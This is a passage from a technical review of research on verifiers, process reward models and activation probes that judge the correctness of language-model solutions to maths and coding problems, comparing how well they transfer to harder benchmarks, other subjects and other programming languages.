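Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B as a verifier on GSM8K alone and used it to choose among 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Accuracy was 28% with a single solution per problem and 44.6% with the verifier's choices. The verifier also did better than taking the most common answer, a method that needs no training.

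One GSM8K solution shows how writing a critique can help. In the problem, a man buys two services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution misses the word "each" and prices the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16. An outcome reward model scored it 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier worked out the price of the pair and scored it 0.0015. On a MATH problem where the solver made a mistake simplifying an equation, the outcome reward model gave 0.827 and the verifier gave 0.438, which still leaned towards incorrect but much less decisively.

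Outcome reward models also worked on harder problems than those they were trained on. One trained on the same GSM8K problems needed 32 solutions per MATH problem to match the critique-writing verifier's performance with five. On the abstract algebra questions in MMLU, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 50% with the outcome reward model and to 53.5% with critiques. Most of that gain came without critiques, and the last 3.5 points amount to three or four questions, since MMLU has only 100 on the subject. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that outcome reward models trained on the easier MATH problems also work on the harder ones.

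These gains are real, but a fairly poor judge of individual solutions could produce them. Suppose that a solver gets 28% of its solutions right on every problem, and that a verifier accepts 70% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are right is

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.28}{0.7\times 0.28+0.3\times 0.72}\approx 0.48$$

A verifier that misjudges three solutions in ten would still raise accuracy from 28% to 48% if we picked any solution it accepted. Real problems vary, and on some of them all 32 solutions are wrong, so the verifier trained on GSM8K must have been better than this one. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues did not train a verifier on MATH for comparison, so it is unknown how much performance the GSM8K verifier lost in the move to MATH.

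### Finding the first faulty step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave verifiers a harder task. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Mathematicians marked the first faulty step in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. At least three mathematicians had to agree on each label, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few agreed.

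If a verifier locates the first error in a share $a$ of the faulty solutions and passes a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is the harmonic mean

$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that passes every solution scores 0, however many of them are sound. Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, although F1 usually combines precision and recall.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared process reward models with general language models that they simply prompted to check each step. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 100:

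| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini (prompted) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

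Skywork's model scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 22.9 on OlympiadBench, while o1-mini's score dropped by only six points. Models have improved since. In *LeanPRM* (2026), an 8B model with no training as a verifier scored 79.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the best process reward model in the table, though the two scores may not use exactly the same measure.

Some of Skywork's fall comes from longer solutions. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, and each extra step is another chance of a false alarm. Skywork's model passed 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which implies a false alarm on about 3.6% of steps. At that rate it would have passed about 73% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, but it passed 31.9%, so its false alarm rate per step more than tripled.

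A right answer is also weaker evidence of a sound solution on harder problems. The share of right-answer solutions that contained a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Piotrowski and colleagues' view that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer therefore fits GSM8K but not olympiad problems. This affects any probe or verifier that learns from final answers, because on harder sets more of the solutions labelled correct are flawed. Skywork's model located the error in only 13% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 65%.

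### The best labels on GSM8K were the worst on olympiad problems

The models in the table differ in size, data and starting point, so their scores can't show why some carry over to harder maths better than others. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of the same 7B model on the same 860,000 solutions, each with different step labels. The first used Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations per step, and the second used labels from Qwen2.5-72B, a larger language model acting as judge. They trained a third version on the human labels in PRM800K, which cover different solutions and only MATH problems.

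| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Sound OlympiadBench solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 41.3% |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 87.3% |

The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best on GSM8K but by far the worst on olympiad problems, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would have chosen the wrong verifier for the harder problems.

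Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a Monte Carlo label measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is right. That chance depends heavily on difficulty. Suppose a step is right, and it is labelled wrong only if all eight continuations from it fail. If each continuation has a 50% chance of solving the problem, all eight fail only 0.4% of the time. If the rest of the problem is harder and each has a 5% chance, all eight fail 66% of the time ($0.95^8$), so the right step is usually labelled wrong. A verifier trained on such labels partly learns to give low scores to hard problems. This would explain the false alarms on OlympiadBench, where the verifier rejected more than half of the sound solutions.

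The other two verifiers mostly made the opposite mistake. The one trained on the judge's labels passed nearly every sound OlympiadBench solution but located the error in only 25% of the faulty ones. It scored 39.4 on OlympiadBench, compared with 54.6 for the judge itself, so training on the labels had not given it all of the judge's ability.

Labels can also be improved without human annotators. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the verifier trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their released 7B and 72B models use this filter. Sun and colleagues instead divide the chance of success after a step by the chance of success from the problem alone, and label the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. This should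 remove much of the effect of difficulty, but they tested the resulting verifiers only on MATH. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tests another replacement for Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench and reports higher scores on all four sets.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar solutions

A harder benchmark brings new questions, and the solutions being checked may also come from a model whose style was absent from the verifier's training data. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate problems in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*. In their example, a puzzle about five numbers added in pairs, GPT-4o reasons about the sums, a 72B Qwen model sets up equations, and a 1.5B Qwen model tries out cases. A verifier trained on one model's solutions might misjudge another's, even when the question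 is familiar.

The verifier, RetrievalPRM, uses a collection of labelled solutions to handle both unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar solutions. A program converts each new question into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the questions in the collection with the most similar vectors, and puts them in the prompt with their labelled solutions. It then searches the solutions to a wider group of similar questions for steps that resemble the one under review, and adds those to the prompt. The search is restricted to similar questions because the letter $p$ may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. The verifier then judges the step, with instructions to ignore the examples if they don't help.

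Zhu and colleagues trained versions with and without each kind of retrieval and tested them on ProcessBench.

| Retrieval | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

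Retrieval added 5.9 points on average. Zhu and colleagues say that their gains grow with difficulty, which is true when their verifier is compared with the earlier one trained on PRM800K. But part of that lead doesn't come from retrieval, since their verifier beat the earlier one by 3.4 points even without it. Retrieval itself added the most on GSM8K, where the gain was nine points.

The likely reason is that the verifier was trained only on MATH solutions, while the collection also held solutions to GSM8K problems, so retrieval gave the verifier marked examples from the benchmark it was being tested on. The collection had no olympiad problems, and the gains on those were 4.4 and 6.4 points. These gains are useful, but the verifier's score on Omni-MATH is still 14 points below its score on MATH. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is small and that similarly worded questions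 may need quite different mathematics.

The experiment also separates the two problems less clearly than the method does. It shows that similar steps help, but not that an unfamiliar style caused the harm. Testing that would require keeping the questions fixed and changing only the solver. Piotrowski and colleagues did something like this in only one case, and Llama's probe ranked Phi's solutions about as well as Phi's own probe did.

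### Verifiers trained on maths and used on other subjects

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, compared a probe with process reward models on tasks very different from the mathematics both were trained on. Their probe is a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that reads the solver's activations at all layers and scores each step. The process reward models were up to 810 times larger. They trained the probe on about 32,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to the MATH problems used in PRM800K. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps, given the correct answer.

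The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, one flags steps as wrong, starting with the most suspicious, and averages the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong as more are flagged. Random flagging is expected to score the share of all steps that are wrong, which differs greatly between tasks, whereas its expected score under AUROC is the same for every task.

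| Task | Random flagging | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Probe, self-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| ProofNet (university-level proofs) | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Trip planning | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Meeting planning | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Calendar planning | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ScienceQA | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

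The probe beat this process reward model on all five tasks outside mathematics. Ni and colleagues suggest that larger verifiers overfit to mathematics. The probe may also have an advantage because it uses the activations of the model that generates the plan, while a process reward model has to evaluate the plan using its own learned knowledge.

The planning scores are high partly because many planning steps are wrong. A fairer comparison is how far each score gets from the score for random flagging towards a perfect 1. The probe covers 58% of that distance on trip planning, 47% on MATH and only 13% on ProofNet. ProofNet was also the process reward model's worst task. Ni and colleagues class ProofNet as familiar because it is mathematics, but both verifiers did worse on it than on planning. Errors in proofs may be hard for any verifier to detect, and only a probe refitted on ProofNet could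 show how much of the low score comes from transferring the probe from easier maths.

The ability to flag wrong steps across many problems helped little in choosing between several attempts at the same problem. On trip planning, Qwen3-8B solved 8.1% of problems in one attempt, and at least one of five attempts was right on 36.2%. Choosing among the five with the self-labelled probe gave 13.1%, while choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave 7.2%, no better than a single attempt. On calendar planning, the two verifiers were about equal, at 26% and 26.5%, although at least one of the five attempts was right on 60.5% of problems.

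The results are weaker for solvers that reason at length before answering. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned this way, using the probe to choose among its attempts gave an average accuracy of 48.9% on the two question-answering tasks, compared with 45.8% for a single attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest token probabilities, which needs no training, gave 55.3%. Gulati and Wunder likewise found that an untrained score usually beat a probe trained on a different benchmark.

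More varied training problems may help. Ni and colleagues trained one probe on 2,000 similar maths questions and another on 2,000 chosen to differ as much as possible. The varied set raised the average score outside mathematics from 0.525 to 0.578, although the score on StrategyQA fell by about 0.11.

### Frontier problems

The solutions in ProcessBench come from older open models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar contests. Most of these problems require a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. Annotators spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps, of which 58% were right.

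Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for finding the first error, calculated as in ProcessBench, fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and the score of Skywork's 7B model fell from 42.1 to 8.4. Llama 3.3 70B, which Pandit and colleagues prompted as a checker, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Its two reported scores imply that it passed about 98% of the error-free solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the faulty ones. Other weak checkers also approved nearly every step. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the same task.

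Harder problems are only one reason for these falls. The solutions come from much stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The three models that wrote the solutions also checked them, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger solvers. The marking is also stricter. A step counts as wrong if it follows from an earlier mistake or uses a theorem without enough justification, whereas ProcessBench penalises a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. A verifier trained to the looser standard would lose points on Hard2Verify even if the problems were no harder.

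Some verifiers did better when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 74.6 at judging individual steps on its highest reasoning setting, compared with 61.5 on its lowest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

People who expect verification to carry over to harder problems often argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Pandit and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check its own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had solved correctly. They conclude, somewhat optimistically, that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the solver.

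This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that the solver got right. Its share of correct judgements therefore always equals the solver's share of correct steps. To exceed that share, a checker only has to catch more bad steps than the number of good steps it wrongly rejects. This is a low bar, and a checker can clear it and still be unreliable. Pandit and colleagues also found that the ranking of checkers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that some solving ability may be needed for checking.

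Getting better at solving problems isn't always enough to make a model a better verifier. In *LeanPRM*, reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a 4B model's accuracy at solving them from 30.0% to 47.5%. Its accuracy as a verifier stayed within a point of the untrained model's on *LeanPRM*'s own benchmark of proofs and was lower than the untrained model's on every outside benchmark. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that training verifiers to imitate correct solutions improved them, but they combined this with training on verification, and too much imitation did harm. Training on verification doesn't always improve results on other benchmarks either. Training on *LeanPRM*'s step labels raised an 8B model's score on the paper's own benchmark from 45.7 to 75.0 but left its ProcessBench score almost unchanged.

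The best evidence that verification carries over from easy to hard problems comes from choosing among several solutions, where a verifier can misjudge many of them and still be useful. Even then, it may not beat taking the most common answer. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used verifiers to choose among eight OlympiadBench solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all the older process reward models scored below the 44.4% achieved by taking the most common answer. Their own 7B model reached 47.6%. The most any verifier could have reached was 59.6%, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight. The evidence against comes mainly from judging single solutions and steps, which is what a user needs when deciding whether to trust an answer. Verifiers trained on school and competition maths have failed badly at this on olympiad problems, although better labels and stronger models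 have greatly reduced the drop in performance.

Recent work on proofs trains verifiers on hard material and guards against their tendency to accept flawed proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains its verifier with reinforcement learning, rewarding critiques that agree with experts' assessments. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. If a single check accepted 70% of flawed proofs and 97% of sound ones, and the checks were independent, requiring all eight to agree would accept 6% of the flawed proofs and 78% of the sound ones. A majority vote would accept more flawed proofs than a single check. Real checks tend to miss the same errors, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. The whole system still reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

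## Correctness or difficulty in probes on code and on questions alone

Ni and colleagues' probe flagged wrong steps well across many planning problems but helped much less in choosing between several attempts at the same one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example of how this can happen. A model answers an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score that is 1 for every answer to the easy problem and 0 for every answer to the hard one only identifies the problem.

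Ten answers are right and ten are wrong, which makes 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 81 pairs the right answer comes from the easy problem and the wrong one from the hard problem, and the score ranks them properly. In 18 pairs both answers come from the same problem and tie. In the one remaining pair, the right answer comes from the hard problem and loses. Counting ties as half gives

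$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{81 + \tfrac12\times 18}{100} = 0.90$$

This is the pooled AUROC, which compares answers regardless of problem. Within-problem AUROC compares only answers to the same problem, and here it is 0.5. The score is therefore excellent for deciding which problem a person should look at, but no better than chance at choosing one of the ten answers.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

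$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

$\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs whose answers are to the same problem. It is 0.18 in the example but would be about 0.0004 with 500 problems of each kind, so within-problem ranking would hardly affect the total. With one answer per problem, as in Gulati and Wunder's experiments, $\lambda$ is zero.

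Difficulty alone can produce a high pooled AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths problems and scored each by whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt. This score uses neither the question nor the answer, and its AUROC was 0.873, about as high as LiLaVe's on GSM8K. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, models that carry out a task over many turns. A score based only on task difficulty reached 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors based on the run itself reached 0.73 to 0.75 pooled, but at most 0.54 within tasks.

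Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads activations after the first four tokens of an answer. Its pooled AUROC on MATH problems was 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it was 0.496. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, which suggests that the probe had detected information about the question that faded as the model wrote more.

Bulut predicts that the same test would greatly reduce the AUROCs of Zhang and colleagues' probes for intermediate answers, but has not run it. Some within-problem signal would probably remain. Li and Zhu's verifiers, for example, could rank answers to the same problem from activations at the end of the response. On logic puzzles, a probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. It scored the right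 answer above a wrong one to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so most of the signal was available in the text.

### Program correctness in new benchmarks and languages

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports both pooled and within-problem AUROC for code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem, and the benchmarks' tests showed which programs worked. Campos and colleagues then showed each program to the model that wrote it and asked for a one-word verdict, Yes or No.

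A probe can therefore predict either program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, or verdict correctness, which is whether the model's Yes or No is right. A model that rejects a faulty program gives a correct verdict on an incorrect program.

Campos and colleagues compared six predictors:

- **Confidence** is the probability of "Yes" when predicting program correctness, and the probability of the verdict given when predicting verdict correctness.
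- **The probe** is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the end of the judging prompt.
- **LAT** subtracts the activations for a failing program from those for a passing program for the same problem, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most.
- **EigenScore** measures how widely activations spread across several programs for one problem. It scores problems, not individual programs.
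- **The value probe** and **counterfactual simulation** use only the part of the activations that controls the verdict.

They moved the trained predictors between LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries. They also moved them between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same contest problems, with separate problems for training and testing. Each pair in the table below gives the pooled AUROC for program correctness, first after training on the same benchmark or language used for testing, then after training on a different one.

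| Model | Predictor | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Confidence | 0.815 → 0.815 | 0.648 → 0.650 | 0.759 → 0.755 |
| Qwen | Probe | 0.844 → 0.697 | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.878 → 0.790 |
| Qwen | LAT | 0.844 → 0.731 | 0.590 → 0.580 | 0.807 → 0.799 |
| Qwen | Counterfactual simulation | 0.839 → 0.813 | 0.635 → 0.644 | 0.848 → 0.806 |
| Qwen | Value probe | 0.838 → 0.815 | 0.664 → 0.642 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
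| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.723 → 0.721 | 0.646 → 0.648 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| gpt-oss | Probe | 0.793 → 0.690 | 0.649 → 0.575 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| gpt-oss | LAT | 0.767 → 0.676 | 0.608 → 0.618 | 0.760 → 0.666 |
| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.780 → 0.724 | 0.652 → 0.647 | 0.820 → 0.710 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 0.803 → 0.712 | 0.652 → 0.638 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that predictors of program correctness transfer between benchmarks. The predictors did stay above chance, but on a benchmark they hadn't been trained on, none beat confidence by more than 0.01, and confidence needs no labels except to choose one temperature setting. Across languages, LAT and the two causal methods kept a lead of about 0.05 over confidence for Qwen, but no trained predictor was significantly ahead for gpt-oss.

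Within problems, every predictor was weak after a change of language, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64 for both models, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when problems were pooled. To test how much of the probe's performance came from the problem alone, Campos and colleagues trained it on activations from the end of the problem statement, before the model had written any code. They compared it with probes that used activations from the end of the finished code and the end of the judging prompt. Each pair of results again lists the same language first, then a different one.

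| Probe reads | Qwen, pooled | Qwen, within problems | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.891 → 0.755 | 0.514 → 0.531 | 0.720 → 0.669 | 0.524 → 0.478 |
| End of the code | 0.895 → 0.795 | 0.620 → 0.627 | 0.864 → 0.673 | 0.781 → 0.623 |
| Judging prompt | 0.886 → 0.779 | 0.553 → 0.540 | 0.851 → 0.704 | 0.772 → 0.609 |

For Qwen in the same language, giving the probe the program as well as the question did not improve the pooled AUROC. A probe given only the question reached 0.89, which would normally count as good detection of faulty code.

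For gpt-oss, by contrast, the probes that saw the code reached 0.77 to 0.78 within problems in the same language, so the activations do contain information about individual programs. Most of that advantage disappeared in a new language.

A probe given only the problem should give every program for that problem the same score, so its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5. The reported values run from 0.478 to 0.531, presumably because rounding breaks the ties. Differences of 0.03 in the within-problem columns therefore mean little.

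EigenScore has no trained weights that could fail to transfer, but it was still unreliable. Campos and colleagues used it to predict whether at least half of a model's programs for a problem would pass. Its AUROC for Qwen was 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench, and for gpt-oss it was 0.660 on LiveCodeBench and 0.518 on BigCodeBench. Confidence was never a significantly worse predictor than EigenScore.

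### Probing only what controls the verdict

An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations that correlates with correctness in its training data. Causal localisation restricts the probe to the part of the activations that determines the model's answer, in the hope that this part works the same way on new inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues developed the approach on language tasks in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In one task, Llama 3 8B had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Changing the currency format lowered an ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.955 to 0.627, but lowered that of counterfactual simulation only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests. Most of the tests changed the wording or format but not the task, which is a milder shift than a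 new benchmark.

Campos and colleagues adapted the method to code in four steps:

1. Take two programs that the model judged correctly, a base $b$ and a source $s$, and run the model on each as far as a chosen layer.
2. Copy part of the source's activations into the base's. With $R$ a matrix whose six columns mark out the part to copy, the base's activations become

$$h' = h(b) + RR^{\top}\bigl(h(s)-h(b)\bigr)$$

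3. Let the model finish the base run, and adjust $R$ until the model gives the source's verdict. If the source was a working program and the base a faulty one, the answer should flip from No to Yes.
4. Keep only the six numbers $R^{\top}h$ for each new program, and fit a logistic regression to them. This is the value probe.

To predict whether a verdict is correct, the value probe learns to tell Yes from No, and its score is the distance of its output from 0.5. Counterfactual simulation instead copies a new program's six numbers into 16 fixed base runs and measures how consistently the model then gives the new program's verdict.

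These are the AUROCs for verdict correctness, in the same format as before:

| Model | Predictor | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | Three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Confidence | 0.672 → 0.669 | 0.555 → 0.552 | 0.644 → 0.643 |
| Qwen | Probe | 0.699 → 0.516 | 0.639 → 0.480 | 0.761 → 0.668 |
| Qwen | Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 → 0.680 | 0.560 → 0.453 | 0.759 → 0.728 |
| Qwen | Value probe | 0.740 → 0.695 | 0.579 → 0.485 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
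| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.569 → 0.544 | 0.597 → 0.598 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
| gpt-oss | Probe | 0.829 → 0.476 | 0.507 → 0.478 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.779 → 0.556 | 0.601 → 0.572 | 0.808 → 0.691 |
| gpt-oss | Value probe | 0.695 → 0.605 | 0.600 → 0.599 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

The advantage held for Qwen across languages. The value probe beat the best non-causal predictor for each language pair by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). Probes on six randomly chosen dimensions reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain came from finding the right dimensions, not from using few of them. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe, although it needs 16 extra runs per program.

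This result did not hold elsewhere. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the other methods across languages, and for program correctness, neither beat the best non-causal predictor on either model. When Campos and colleagues moved Qwen's predictors from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, both causal methods scored below 0.5.

Even Qwen's gain across languages came from identifying problems on which its verdicts are unreliable. Within problems, the ordinary probe and both causal methods scored almost the same, at 0.616 to 0.618. Controlling the verdict also did not guarantee a useful score. At some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six numbers produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but the value probe there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language.

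Whether gpt-oss answered Yes or No may explain much of the ordinary probe's performance on that model. Campos and colleagues report how many programs passed, how many the model accepted and how accurate its verdicts were, which is enough to calculate how often each verdict was right. In one of their three splits of the data, gpt-oss's Yes was right about 89% of the time on LiveCodeBench and its No only 27%. A rule that treats every Yes as right and every No as wrong would have an AUROC of 0.81 there, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, Yes was right about 59% of the time and No 64%, so the same rule would score 0.47, almost exactly what the probe scored after the move.

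This doesn't prove that the probe learned the rule, but it could have, because it reads activations from just before the model answers. If it did, that would also explain why new languages hurt its performance less than a new benchmark did. In all three languages, gpt-oss's Yes answers remained more reliable than its No answers, and the rule would average about 0.70, roughly the same as the best trained predictor after a change of language.

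### Probes that read only the question

Some researchers deliberately leave the answer out. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations at the end of a question and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_1$) and incorrectly ($\mu_0$). Their probe scores a new question by how far its activations lie along the line from one average to the other:

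$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0\rVert},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_0+\mu_1)$$

They trained it on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they trained a classifier on text embeddings of the same questions, which contain nothing specific to the model. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

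| Test questions | Probe | Text-embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA the text classifier was better for five of the six models, but it transferred much worse. The activations must therefore contain something about the model's own knowledge that isn't in the wording of the question. Some models answered "I don't know" without being asked to, usually on questions the probe had given very low scores.

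Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie in different directions in the activations. Their results count against this, because the trivia probe predicted success on sums such as 5 plus 2 very well. It failed on the multi-step word problems in GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the trivia probe's problem was that it didn't transfer. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K questions right, whereas Llama 3.1 8B got 82% in Gulati and Wunder's experiments. The prompt probably led the models to answer without writing out their working, so the result may not apply to models that do.

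For maths, a question-only probe seems to detect difficulty that is much the same for different models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's activations for the same question. They also tested the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, because the models' results matched on about three-quarters of questions or more. On this subset, a model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. The maths result fits the similar results of Llama's and Phi's probes on Phi's solutions.

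Ordinary signs of uncertainty also reflect how difficult a problem is for models in general. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) looked only at competition problems that a model had solved correctly. The model's solutions were still longer, and its answers less stable under rewording, on problems that more of the other models got wrong. The correlations were 0.54 for length and 0.49 for instability. A probe that relies on such signs will tend to give lower scores to correct answers on hard problems.

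*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) separated what people find hard from what a model finds hard, using nearly 4,000 problems from the AMC exam, with human difficulty measured from students' results. Probes on activations from the end of the prompt predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

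More reasoning made the model's success harder to predict in advance. As gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. That fall is less certain than it looks because the figures average three benchmarks, including the 2025 AIME, where the model got only two of the 30 problems wrong at high effort. The AUROC of a small neural network probe fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The AMC results are firmer. The correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, while the correlation with human difficulty barely moved. Changing how long the model reasons can therefore change which problems it fails.

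On code, the vocabulary of the problem statement was almost as informative as the activations. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.91 and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.86. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-frequency classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 to 0.81. Subhnil and colleagues' text features came similarly close to their probe on hard maths.

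A probe that detects difficulty rather than correctness can still help decide where to spend computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort. This matched the accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost on MATH and 37% lower on the 2025 AIME. They didn't test whether a probe trained on maths would work on code.

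### Correctness or the model's own belief

Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as a confound, but another remains. A model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct is usually right, so a probe trained on correctness labels may have learned to detect that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by examining cases where the model's judgement was wrong.

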